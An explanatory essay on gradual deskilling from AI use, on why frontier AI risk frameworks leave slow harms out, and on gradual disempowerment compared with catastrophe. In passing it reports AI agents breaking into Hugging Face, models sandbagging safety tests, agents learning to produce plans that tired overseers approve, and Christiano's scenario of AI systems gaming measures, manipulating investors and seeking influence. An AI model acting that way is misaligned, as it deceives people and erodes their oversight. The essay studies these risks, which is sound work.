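But Nixon writes mostly about harm that powerful people and companies do to poor communities, which get little or nothing in return. Many people use AI voluntarily and benefit from it straight away, so "violence" is a misleading word for a student who lets a chatbot write his essay. Nixon's victims also often know exactly what is happening to them. Villagers beside a polluted river can smell it, but they struggle to get anyone else to listen. Publicity would help them, whereas a person losing a skill to AI may be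 the last to suspect it and would first need a measurement that shows the loss.

### Seeing a decline that isn't there

A claim that people have lost ability can become impossible to disprove, as can a claim that they have lost meaning. Someone can always say that good output only shows AI is masking the loss, that confident people are misjudging their own ability, and that staff are unconcerned because their sense of what is normal has shifted.

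People have also worried about new media many times before, including radio, though hardly anyone now worries about children listening to it. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben recalls a 1941 paper in which the American paediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films.

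Orben describes a four-stage cycle. A new technology becomes popular and people start to worry about it, often on behalf of children. Politicians ask scientists for answers. The scientists have no theory that carries over from the previous technology, so they start almost from scratch and progress slowly. Before they reach firm conclusions, another technology arrives and attention moves on. Research on AI and thinking, with its small samples, single sessions and new names for old ideas, fits parts of this description well.

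The cycle of panics over new technology doesn't show that any particular worry is wrong. Part of Orben's complaint is that research moves too slowly to tell. We also tend to remember worries as panics only when they were mistaken, so a list of past panics leaves out the correct ones and makes worry look more foolish than it is. AI also differs from radio because it can do a child's homework.

There is stronger evidence that people imagine declines in other people. John Protzko and Jonathan Schooler (2019) found that American adults generally thought children were worse than in the past, and that adults who read a lot were especially likely to think children no longer enjoyed reading. Protzko and Schooler suggest that people partly project their present selves onto the children they remember. If so, an experienced programmer who is sure that today's juniors can't debug may be remembering past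 juniors as better than they were.

People in at least 60 countries say that morality is declining. Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert (2023) checked this belief against surveys that asked people, over several decades, how those around them behaved at the time. The answers barely changed, but they should have become more negative if morality had declined.

This seems to conflict with Pauly, who wanted scientists to take old fishing anecdotes more seriously, but accounts written down at the time differ from present-day memories because later nostalgia can't have distorted them. Old test papers, repair logs and training records are therefore better evidence of a lost skill than the recollections of senior staff or the confidence of new staff that nothing has changed.

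Even good records can be misleading if the work has changed. Suppose half the faults a technician handles are easy, and she fixes 95% of those and 65% of the hard ones. If the AI takes over all the easy faults, her success rate drops from 80% to 65% without any loss of skill. To tell whether her skill has changed, her manager would need to compare her results on the same kinds of fault before and after the change.

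A hidden loss should therefore show up in a withdrawal test. It should affect the skills people handed over to AI more than the ones they kept using, and it should begin after they started using AI. We wouldn't expect an imagined loss to follow this pattern. The Turkish pupils' loss showed up in such a test, which had a randomly chosen comparison group. The claim that AI is making a whole generation unable to think doesn't yet meet any of these conditions.

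## Why do AI risk frameworks mostly leave slow harms out?

If users and their managers can't see a loss of skill, somebody else has to look for it. The largest AI companies already test new models for dangers before releasing them, so they may seem well placed to do this. Their published risk frameworks set out which dangers they test for and what they will do if a model poses one. The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind cover dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, but not the gradual loss of skill.

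### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The company closely tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Adding a category can delay a product, because OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a model that reaches the "High" threshold in any category. At the "Critical" threshold, it needs them even during development.

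This is the framework's second version, from April 2025. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) said the company would revise the framework, shortly after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. The planned changes concern monitoring, alignment and security, so they seem unlikely to add slow harms. OpenAI was still applying the framework in September, when its *Path to Astra* announced that a model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity for the first time.

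OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets all five of these criteria:

| Criterion | What it requires | Does gradual deskilling meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path from frontier AI to severe harm | Probably |
| Measurable | Tests of a model's capabilities that closely track the potential for harm | Not at present |
| Severe | A plausible way to reach the threshold for severe harm | Arguable |
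| Net new | An outcome that people couldn't bring about without frontier AI, at the same scale or cost, using tools from about 2021 | Arguable |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel immediately, or that nobody can feasibly repair | Usually not |

To count a risk as **plausible**, OpenAI asks for an identifiable path from frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, to the harm. It doesn't ask for proof that anyone has followed that path. It is easy to describe how deskilling could lead to deaths. Doctors could come to rely on an AI system, get worse at diagnosis without it, and miss cancers when it fails. But the colonoscopy system was a specialised tool for spotting growths, and the accountants lost their skill by relying on software older than ChatGPT, so neither case involved frontier AI.

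**Measurable.** This criterion is about testing the model, but deskilling depends heavily on how people use it. In the Turkish mathematics trial, the ordinary chatbot and the tutor ran on the same model, but only the chatbot lowered pupils' later scores. Nobody could have predicted both results by testing the model alone. OpenAI could test how readily a model gives complete answers, but customer-service workers seem to have learned from ready-made replies, so such a test might not track the harm closely. Researchers can measure deskilling in people, but that doesn't satisfy the criterion as OpenAI words it.

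**Severe.** Deskilling could be severe enough only if many small harms can be added together. Suppose doctors' lost skill causes 300 extra deaths a year across a large country. After ten years, 3,000 people have died, which reaches OpenAI's threshold. If 100 million workers each lose skills worth $500 a year, the damage reaches $200 billion in four years. These figures are made up, and they ignore what people gain from AI. OpenAI doesn't specify whether gains would count against the damage.

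A simultaneous loss of skill in many jobs could meet the "net new" criterion, which includes outcomes that are new in scale. People lost skills to machines long before 2021, as the pilots and accountants did, but no tool available in 2021 could write essays, computer code and legal letters for hundreds of millions of people.

OpenAI's criterion requires a harm to be instantaneous or irremediable. Deskilling is slow by definition, so it can qualify only if it is irremediable. A programmer who has forgotten how to debug can practise again, but a profession that has lost its last competent teachers may be unable to recover. Whether deskilling qualifies therefore depends on which outcome OpenAI considers. The permanent loss of a medical skill could meet the criterion, while a 10% drop in doctors' unassisted performance does not.

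This last requirement is sensible in that a company doesn't need to prepare as thoroughly for a harm it can notice and reverse later. But somebody has to notice in time, which is doubtful when good results with AI hide the loss.

### What happened to persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's framework tracked persuasion, the risk that people would use models to change others' beliefs on a large scale. The second version dropped it because, OpenAI said, it did not fit the criteria. The company added that many of the problems need "solutions at a systemic or societal level". One could say much the same of deskilling, which depends a good deal on how schools and employers use AI.

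OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework but still addresses it through other safety work, which the company says covers many harms below the severe threshold. For example, it bans the use of its products for political campaigning and investigates people who misuse them.

The nearest equivalent for deskilling is probably the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) announced a revision organised around five values, including human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A chatbot that followed this value might offer a pupil a hint before giving her the answer.

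But OpenAI calls another of the five values, faithfulness to human intent, the foundation of its approach, and the pupil may just want the answer. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company also accepts that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version of its guidelines. And the value has no threshold attached, so nothing in the Preparedness Framework would require OpenAI to delay releasing a model that made its users less able to act for themselves.

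### Other companies and the EU

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similar priorities. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026, focuses on catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons and the automation of AI research. Anthropic also publishes research on slow harms, including the study of disempowerment in conversations with Claude and the experiment with Python programmers, but no threshold in the policy depends on such findings.

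In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and other dangers. The new category covers models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The framework now includes effects on users' minds, but only where they could lead to severe harm. Manipulation in this sense does not include a student's gradual loss of the ability to write an essay.

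The EU AI Act has a broader definition. A systemic risk under the Act is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and can spread at scale. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A widespread loss of skill could well count as harm to society, even if it happened slowly. But such a loss fits less well with the requirement that the risk be specific to the most capable models, because pupils can also use weaker models to do their homework.

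The Act's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, is narrower in practice. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. They must also consider whether their models pose other systemic risks, and the Code's examples include risks to public mental health. A company could therefore add deskilling on its own initiative.

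OpenAI hasn't done so. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the EU code and a Californian law on frontier AI and published in May 2026, lists only the same four risks. Its definition of systemic risk includes contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. That threshold is far lower than the one in the Preparedness Framework, but it suits slow harms even less because it counts only single incidents. In the example of the doctors, 3,000 patients die over ten years, but no incident kills more than one. The word "includes" means the definition could cover other kinds of severe harm, but OpenAI hasn't applied it to slow ones.

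The same document added harmful manipulation, a risk much like the one OpenAI had dropped a year earlier. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and thinks that monitoring after release will often work better than testing models beforehand. It presumably made the change because of the EU code. So the lack of a good test doesn't prevent a company from listing a risk if regulators ask it to.

### How rarely AI researchers study these harms

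Companies draw on academic research when they decide what to test, and AI researchers seem to give slow harms very little attention. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched papers from leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the main conferences on language processing. Only 10 of about 18,000 papers in 2025 dealt with threats to cognition or mental health, and none dealt with deskilling. By comparison, more than 2,000 were about AI safety.

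They also searched technical documents for seven families of AI models, including GPT, Gemini and Claude, released between 2022 and 2025. Companies discussed discrimination and hate speech from the beginning and paid more attention to weapons and cybersecurity in the last two years, but they said much less about people relying too heavily on AI. The search ended before OpenAI made human agency one of its five values.

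The count of zero papers on deskilling is approximate, because Chalkidis and Søgaard searched only titles and abstracts and had too many papers to check the results by hand. Their keywords for deskilling were "offload", "deskill" and "skill degradation", so the search would have missed a paper called *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* unless its abstract used one of them. They accept that the search shows general trends and not exact numbers.

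Even if the search missed nine in ten papers on cognition and mental health, the true number would be about 100, or 0.6% of the total. The bigger limitation is the choice of conferences, because relevant research also appears elsewhere. Budzyń and colleagues published their colonoscopy study in a medical journal, and Lee and colleagues presented their survey of critical thinking at a conference on how people use computers. The count is good evidence that technical AI researchers neglect deskilling, but not that researchers in general do.

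Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five causes, which they say are based heavily on their own perception:

- **Regulation.** Companies give priority to risks that the law requires them to address.
- **Commercial incentives.** Blocking offensive content makes customers more comfortable, but encouraging them to use AI less reduces revenue.
- **Tangibility.** Harm to someone's thinking is harder to spot than harmful content.
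- **Easy progress.** Researchers prefer problems with ready-made data, and slow harms may only appear over many conversations.
- **Industry influence on universities.** AI companies have the money, computers and staff, so academics tend to follow their interests.

The return of manipulation to OpenAI's list supports the first of these explanations. The commercial explanation is plausible but incomplete, since a school might pay more for a tutor that is shown to protect its pupils' skills. Industry influence can't explain why the study of programmers' skills came from Anthropic. Differences in expertise may account for much of the count, since people who train AI models rarely know how to study human learning, and the people who can study it publish elsewhere.

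### Lists that include slow harms

Some broader surveys of AI risk do include slow harms. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments commissioned after a summit in 2023, has a section on "risks to human autonomy" among its systemic risks, next to effects on the labour market. The section covers companion chatbots and early evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking and encourage automation bias.

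The section is about seven pages long, roughly the same length as the one on biological and chemical risks. Bengio and colleagues included it even though they had narrowed their scope to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, all of which the 2025 edition had covered. So a group of experts working on advanced AI didn't consider slow harms too minor or speculative to discuss.

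The AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) is a catalogue of risks drawn from many earlier lists. One of its seven domains, human-computer interaction, covers overreliance on AI and the loss of human agency and autonomy. That loss includes people becoming mentally weaker because they hand key decisions to AI systems. Deskilling therefore has a fairly clear place in the catalogue, which records what people have worried about but doesn't estimate how likely each harm is.

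Including a risk in a company's framework creates many more obligations than including it in these documents. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, and nobody has to act on a new entry in MIT's catalogue. If OpenAI added deskilling to its tracked categories, it would have to define a threshold, test its major new models against it, and hold back any that crossed it without sufficient safeguards. It is therefore reasonable for the lists to differ somewhat, even if everyone agrees about the harm.

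### Is it right to leave them out?

Companies have a good reason to keep their frameworks short. OpenAI says it set a high bar for including risks so that the most severe ones get attention in proportion to their size. In August 2026 it paused some of its training for two weeks while it tightened security, and it estimated that its new monitoring would need about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. A team trying to stop AI agents from breaking into other companies' systems has little time to study whether pupils are losing skills such as working with fractions. But most of the work on deskilling would be done by psychologists and education researchers, not by the people who secure OpenAI's servers, so the two problems compete more for money than for staff.

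Companies also need test results before they release a model. They can test in advance whether a model helps a beginner plan a biological attack. To find out whether it weakens skills, they would have to watch people use it for months or years, by which time they would probably have replaced it. This delay is a strong argument against requiring a deskilling test before release, but a weaker one against studying deskilling afterward, the approach OpenAI already prefers for manipulation.

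Another reason is respect for users' choices. A man who has a chatbot write his work emails may have reasonably decided that he has better things to do. If the chatbot made him write his own first draft, he would be annoyed and switch to another. But a teacher may want a pupil to learn what she would rather skip, and a patient doesn't choose whether his doctor keeps up her skills. Users may also not realise what they are choosing. In the experiment by Maier and colleagues, people asked for complete answers less often once they had feedback on how much help they were requesting. Respecting users' choices therefore seems to be a reason to give them that information rather than ignore the harm.

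Critics can reply that a risk now has to be measurable to be counted. Under OpenAI's criteria, a risk that nobody can test for stays off the tracked list, however serious it is. Companies then have less reason to develop a test, so the risk remains untestable. Judging by the conference papers, researchers also seem to prefer harms that are easy to detect.

This criticism is partly right, but OpenAI also considers some risks that it can't yet measure well. Its second list, called Research Categories, covers capabilities that don't meet the five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. The list includes nuclear and radiological weapons, even though OpenAI says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It also includes a model's ability to copy itself or to underperform deliberately on safety tests.

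All of these are things a model might do or help someone do, whereas deskilling is a change in people that can happen when a model does exactly what they ask. That seems a better explanation for its absence from both lists than just the difficulty of measuring it. So a better test of deskilling wouldn't be enough to get it into the framework, because OpenAI would have to start asking what happens to users as well as what its models can do.

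OpenAI also handles uncertainty differently depending on the risk. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold for a danger it tracks because it couldn't rule this out, but it treats uncertainty about deskilling as a reason not to track it. Some of this difference makes sense, because a cyberattack can do its damage within hours, while a slow harm leaves time to gather evidence. But that time is only useful if somebody gathers the evidence, and baselines become harder to get as more people start using AI.

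## How do slow harms compare with catastrophes, and can one lead to the other?

Suppose a country's grid engineers come to rely on an AI system, and after ten years few of them could run the electricity grid without it. They have lost a skill that many of them valued, which is bad even if the system never fails. If it does fail, perhaps in a winter storm, they will take longer to restore power and more people may die. If much the same happens in banks, ministries and newspapers, people could end up with little influence over their society even if none of the systems fail.

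The example contains three claims: slow harms are bad in themselves, they make catastrophes more likely, and they could add up to something as bad as a catastrophe. Each claim needs its own evidence, though people often treat them as one. The Turkish mathematics trial is good evidence that some pupils learned less, but it is very weak evidence about blackouts and hardly any about who will control society.

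### Checking AI systems and coping without them

AI agents carry out many steps on their own, such as editing files or making payments. Companies and regulators often rely on a "human in the loop", a person who approves important steps and intervenes if something goes wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that doing this job weakens the abilities it requires.

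Suppose a programmer at a bank supervises an AI agent that maintains the payment software. The agent asks for her approval dozens of times a day. Like the pharmacist with her prescription software, she soon stops reading the requests closely, a problem known as approval fatigue. She also writes less code herself, so she gradually gets worse at spotting mistakes even when she does read closely. The fatigue might pass after a weekend, but regaining the skill could take months of practice.

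Most of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues review concerns attention and shortcuts, not lost skill. For example, they cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests.

Researchers have measured two parts of the argument. People often accept an AI system's wrong answers, as they did when solving Shaw and Nave's puzzles, and people who learn with AI can end up worse at finding errors, as Shen and Tamkin's programmers did. The rest of the argument is inference, since none of these studies followed people who supervised AI agents for years to see whether they came to catch fewer mistakes or whether this led to a serious accident.

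Even if overseers get worse, accidents won't necessarily become more common, because the AI may improve at the same time. Suppose the programmer used to miss 10% of the agent's mistakes and now misses 40%. If the agent makes half as many mistakes as before, twice as many now get past her. If it makes a tenth as many, the number that get past her falls by 60%. Her loss of skill makes the bank less safe only if it outpaces the agent's improvement, though the mistakes that an improved agent still makes may also be the hardest to spot.

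Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop that would make this race harder to win. If a company counts approvals as successes when it trains an agent, and tired overseers approve plans that sound confident and are easy to skim, the agent will learn to produce such plans. The overseers will then have even less reason to read carefully. Nobody has demonstrated the whole loop. The effect may be weak, because Sharma and colleagues found that selecting chatbot answers for user preference barely changed how often the answers were disempowering, though they didn't test agents.

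One objection is that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results for people to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are changing too fast for people to get used to them. The second point is more convincing, because experience with last year's agent may be a poor guide to how this year's will fail.

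Lost skill also matters when the AI stops working, especially if it stops in many places at once. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through direct software connections, so a failure at one of these companies could affect many other businesses. A hospital that loses its AI system can send patients to the next hospital, but if every hospital in the region loses the same system on the same day, patients depend on what the staff can do without it.

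This is also an inference. An outage of a few hours would do little harm in most jobs, and AI could prevent other disasters, for instance by warning grid engineers about faults they would have missed. There is most reason to worry about jobs where people have to take over from the AI within minutes and the failure is likely to affect everyone at once.

### Can slow harms add up to a catastrophe?

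Philosophers call a risk existential if it could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Most accounts of existential risk from AI involve a sudden event, such as a very capable system seizing power. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis. Her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, is that many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until another event causes a collapse it can't recover from.

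In her main scenario, set in 2040, manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and rights violations get worse together, while automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Her categories don't include loss of skill, but it could weaken a society in the same way.

Whether slow harms lead to catastrophe depends a lot on how quickly societies repair the damage. Suppose a country can survive shocks of up to size 100. If disruptions lower that limit by 5 points a year and repairs restore 3, then after 25 years a shock just over 50 is enough to cause a collapse. If repairs restore all 5 points, the limit stays at 100. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries, but nobody has measured the rate of damage or the rate of repair.

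Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a decline that needn't involve a collapse, which he calls "going out with a whimper". Machine learning is good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, because it can try many approaches and keep the ones that work. Reported crimes are easier to count than actual ones, so a police force with powerful AI might cut reported crime by hiding its failures and discouraging complaints. Similarly, investors might think they are influencing the world when their advisers are only manipulating them into believing it.

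At first, people notice such problems and choose better measures. Eventually the whole system becomes too complicated for them to correct, and Christiano thinks there may be no moment when people agree that things have gone wrong. This resembles masking on the scale of a society.

Christiano also describes a sudden catastrophe, in which some AI systems have learned to seek influence for themselves. During a war or natural disaster, many of them fail or stop cooperating at the same time, and people depend on them too much to recover. Lost human skills would make this much worse, but the systems' own behaviour would be a large part of the cause.

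*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes in more detail how people could lose influence even if no AI system ever tries to take it. The paper argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions need people's work and cooperation. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it has reasons to educate them and not to mistreat too many of them. Companies need workers, whose wages then pay for what companies produce. If AI can do the work more cheaply, these reasons become much weaker.

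Their evidence for this includes states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them. Norway is an exception. It was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so existing institutions seem to matter. But Norway still needs its people as workers, soldiers and officials, and Kulveit and colleagues worry about states that don't need people in any of these roles.

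They make a similar argument about culture. Until now, ideas have needed people to spread them, so an idea that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems could go on spreading such an idea without any human followers.

Losses in one area could also cause losses in another. Suppose AI takes over most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People would then depend on the government for money, but the government would no longer need their work. If the companies used their profits to lobby against the tax, people couldn't threaten to strike, so losing their jobs would also have weakened them politically. Kulveit and colleagues think that people might at first stay rich while losing influence, but that in the extreme case they could lose access to necessities and even die out.

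This argument is mainly about power, not skill. A translator who keeps her languages still loses bargaining power if AI translates more cheaply. But the two are connected, because people who expect AI to take over a profession have less reason to train for it. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect investment in human skill to fall before AI can fully replace that skill. A society that wanted to take work back from AI would then struggle to find people who could do it.

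All of this is a forecast, and people who take it seriously disagree about how likely it is. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects gradual disempowerment by default, even if developers learn to make AI do what its users want, and doubts that humans would survive it for long. In *Gradual disempowerment*, written for people choosing careers, 80,000 Hours is very uncertain how likely the various scenarios are.

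### Would people let it happen?

If developers can make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend (that is, solve alignment), the systems could warn people if they were losing control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes from 2025 that the writer calls very rough, makes this objection. The presidents and company heads who control the leading AI systems would presumably want truthful advice about their own future, and there are only a few dozen of them, so they could agree to slow down.

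However, people don't always want the truth. The same notes describe a possible world in which most people prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down the danger, and companies sell them what they want. Cheng and colleagues' participants did rate sycophantic answers more highly. Leaders may be better at getting frank advice, but a president who knows a race is dangerous may keep racing if she thinks her rivals will. The notes' answer is that leaders who deal with each other repeatedly can learn to cooperate, and that AI could help them negotiate. That seems possible but far from guaranteed.

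People will also keep their formal powers. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, points out that they will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that humans will own the AI companies and receive the profits, even if nobody earns wages any more. If AI systems somehow earned their own money, governments could tax more than half of it.

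Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue but matter less. Politicians might rely on AI systems to draft laws and even to explain existing law. A government that doesn't need its citizens' work also loses little by ignoring them. In Christiano's "whimper" scenario, investors' shares keep rising in value, but the investors still don't get what they want.

The argument from ownership is fairly convincing for people who own a lot. But most people own few shares, so if all income went to owners, most people would lose nearly all their economic power. The notes acknowledge this and call it concentration of power. They include the writer's own guess that, if alignment is solved, a future in which everyone loses power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Someone with no shares and no political office may not care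 much whether she has lost her influence to AI systems or to a few hundred rich people, though the remedies would differ.

In *Why do we need social singularity*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, leave out too much of how societies behave. They describe feedback that makes things worse but not feedback that slows or reverses the harm, and people in their scenarios put up little resistance. New machines have often provoked organised revolts, such as the Luddites' attacks on textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers have already gone on strike partly over AI. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union, for instance, may be better placed than the United States to cushion job losses.

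This is a good objection to the idea of a smooth, worldwide decline. But the Luddites lost, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance to make protest easier to suppress. They also think countries that keep people in charge could fall behind those that don't. Resistance may not be reassuring either, since Jedlička expects that the approach of very powerful AI could cause serious social conflict. His criticism makes gradual disempowerment seem less likely to happen as described, but it doesn't make the future look much safer.

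Another reply is that people can deal with gradual problems as they appear. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that by the time an AI takeover is obvious it may be too late to respond, whereas slow changes give people years to understand them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which includes gradual loss of control among its catastrophic risks, likewise suggests that much of managing it will involve how AI enters society and whether people can still meet their needs. This reply is more reassuring about lost jobs than about lost skills. Millions of people who lose their wages will notice immediately and can vote in response, but the grid engineers might not notice that they have lost their skills until the storm.

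### Comparing the harms directly

Suppose slow harms never cause a catastrophe. They could still be serious enough to deserve attention, but they differ from catastrophes in ways that make the two hard to compare:

| | Gradual loss of ability | Catastrophe caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Short-term losses are already measurable in some groups; nobody has shown a lasting, widespread loss | Estimates rest mostly on judgment and differ widely |
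| Scale | Possibly hundreds of millions of people, most of whom lose a little | From thousands of deaths to everyone |
| Reversibility | Days or weeks for a rusty skill, perhaps never if nobody is left to teach it | Survivors can often rebuild, but the dead don't come back |
| Time to correct | Years, if somebody notices | Possibly hours |
| Who bears the loss | Mostly users, who also get the benefits, but also patients, customers and the next generation of trainees | Often people who had no say and got little benefit |

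Estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction vary widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster, someone with a record of accurate predictions, put it at 0.38%. Katja Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose median answer to a similar question was 5%. But that question combined extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so the answers could cover either a sudden takeover or a gradual loss of influence. AI has also advanced a great deal since the tournament and the survey.

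Even if everyone agreed on the probabilities, they would still have to decide how bad it is to lose an ability compared with losing a life. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills 10 million people, and a 50% chance that 100 million people permanently lose the ability to write a clear argument without AI. The expected losses are 100,000 deaths from the first risk and 50 million people losing the ability from the second. The two risks are equally bad if one death is as bad as 500 people losing that ability.

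If each person killed would otherwise have had 40 more years of healthy life, the break-even value of the ability is 40 years divided by 500, or about 29 days of healthy life. Someone who would give up a year of healthy life to keep the ability should therefore consider the slow harm much worse than the catastrophe, while someone who would give up only a weekend should consider it much less bad. These figures are made up and ignore what people gain from AI, but the ranking reverses depending on how much a person values the ability, even though the probabilities and the number of people affected stay the same.

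Some philosophers reject this kind of sum. T. M. Scanlon (1998) imagines a technician trapped in a television station, suffering painful electric shocks. We can rescue him only by interrupting a football match that millions are watching. Scanlon thinks we should do so however many viewers there are, because no viewer's complaint is nearly as serious as the technician's. If that is right, lost writing skills might never outweigh deaths. But governments routinely accept a few more deaths in exchange for small benefits to many people, such as the time drivers save when speed limits are higher. And losing the ability to reason for oneself may be much worse than missing part of a football match.

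### Which should come first?

In 2023 hundreds of researchers and company leaders signed a statement by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People who put extinction first usually argue that it is permanent and prevents all future generations from existing. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than that between peace and the first war.

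The calculation above also changes if the catastrophe is extinction. Compared with a 0.1% chance that all 8 billion people die, the slow harm would be as bad only if each lost ability were worth more than six years of healthy life, even without counting future generations. Few people would give up that much to keep their writing skills. But this conclusion depends on a small probability that nobody can check, and on whether the money would reduce that probability. It also doesn't address how bad it would be for people to lose many abilities at once.

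Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, take a different view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new technology even when its abilities improve quickly. They consider catastrophes caused by misaligned superintelligent AI speculative, and argue that if AI is a normal technology, diffuse harms such as inequality and the erosion of trust matter far more. They don't expect these harms to disappear by themselves, and want governments to invest in resilience so that society can limit the damage and recover from it.

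Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption is weaker for individuals than for organisations. Pupils didn't wait for their schools to reorganise before using ChatGPT for homework. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of controlling AI systems. If Mitchell and colleagues are right that supervising AI weakens the skills needed to supervise it, those jobs may be a poor safeguard unless employers keep people in practice.

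The two sides often treat their concerns as separate. Kasirzadeh recalls that Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who left Google to speak about the dangers of AI, said in 2023 that the concerns of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru were different from his and not as "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis suggests that the harms Gebru worries about could help cause the outcome Hinton fears.

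If so, people who prioritize preventing extinction have a reason to care about slow harms, but mainly those that would make a society less able to survive a shock. They would care a great deal about whether the grid engineers keep their skills, but very little about whether people write their own wedding toasts.

The comparison also depends on what extra spending would achieve. 80,000 Hours thinks it is unclear which measures would help against gradual disempowerment, and mostly recommends more research. For the grid engineers, regular practice without AI would protect both their skill and the power supply, so their employer doesn't need to settle the dispute first. The choice is harder for a government deciding whether to spend its next million pounds on protecting pupils' writing skills or on preventing AI-assisted attacks, because neither would do much about the other problem.

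## How could gradual loss be measured?

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 scientists that the UN General Assembly created in 2025, published its first review of the evidence on AI in July 2026. It found that researchers have snapshots of AI's effects on people's autonomy and the health of societies, such as case studies and engagement figures, but "not the cumulative trajectory". The United Nations (2026) announcement of the report included the panel's warning that governments that wait for clear evidence may get it too late to use it.

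Suppose a hospital's doctors find growths in 22% of patients when their AI system is off, down from 28% five years ago. The doctors may have lost skill, or newer doctors may never have acquired it. Those who stayed may have worse eyesight because they are five years older. The best doctors may have left for a private clinic, so the hospital is now measuring different people (a selection effect). Or the doctors may still be able to find the growths but not try as hard when the AI is off. These explanations call for different remedies, so the hospital needs measurements that can distinguish between them.

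### Four designs

Researchers have four main ways of testing for a loss, listed here from strongest to weakest:

| Design | Which loss can it detect? | Separates it from ageing? | From selection? | From lower effort? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal test after random assignment | Both deskilling and never-skilling | Yes | Yes, unless many people drop out | Not by itself |
| Staggered introduction across sites | Both, while some sites are still waiting | Yes | Mostly, if the order is random | Not by itself |
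| Repeated unassisted tests of the same people | Mainly deskilling | No | Partly | Not by itself |
| Comparison of cohorts | Mainly never-skilling | Yes, at the same age | No | Not by itself |

In the first design, researchers give AI to a random half of a group, wait, and then test everyone without it. Both halves start out alike and age at the same rate, so a difference at the end most likely comes from the AI. The comparison group is important even if everyone took a baseline test. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, people who never asked for AI help got much better at the puzzles between the first and last tests, presumably through practice. If AI users score 70 on both tests while the others go from 70 to 78, nobody has lost skill, but using AI has kept people from improving by eight points, which testing the AI users alone would not have shown.

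A comparison group without AI also helps in judging remedies. Maier and colleagues gave some AI users feedback on how they asked for help. The feedback raised their test scores above those of other AI users, but only to about the level of people who had never had AI.

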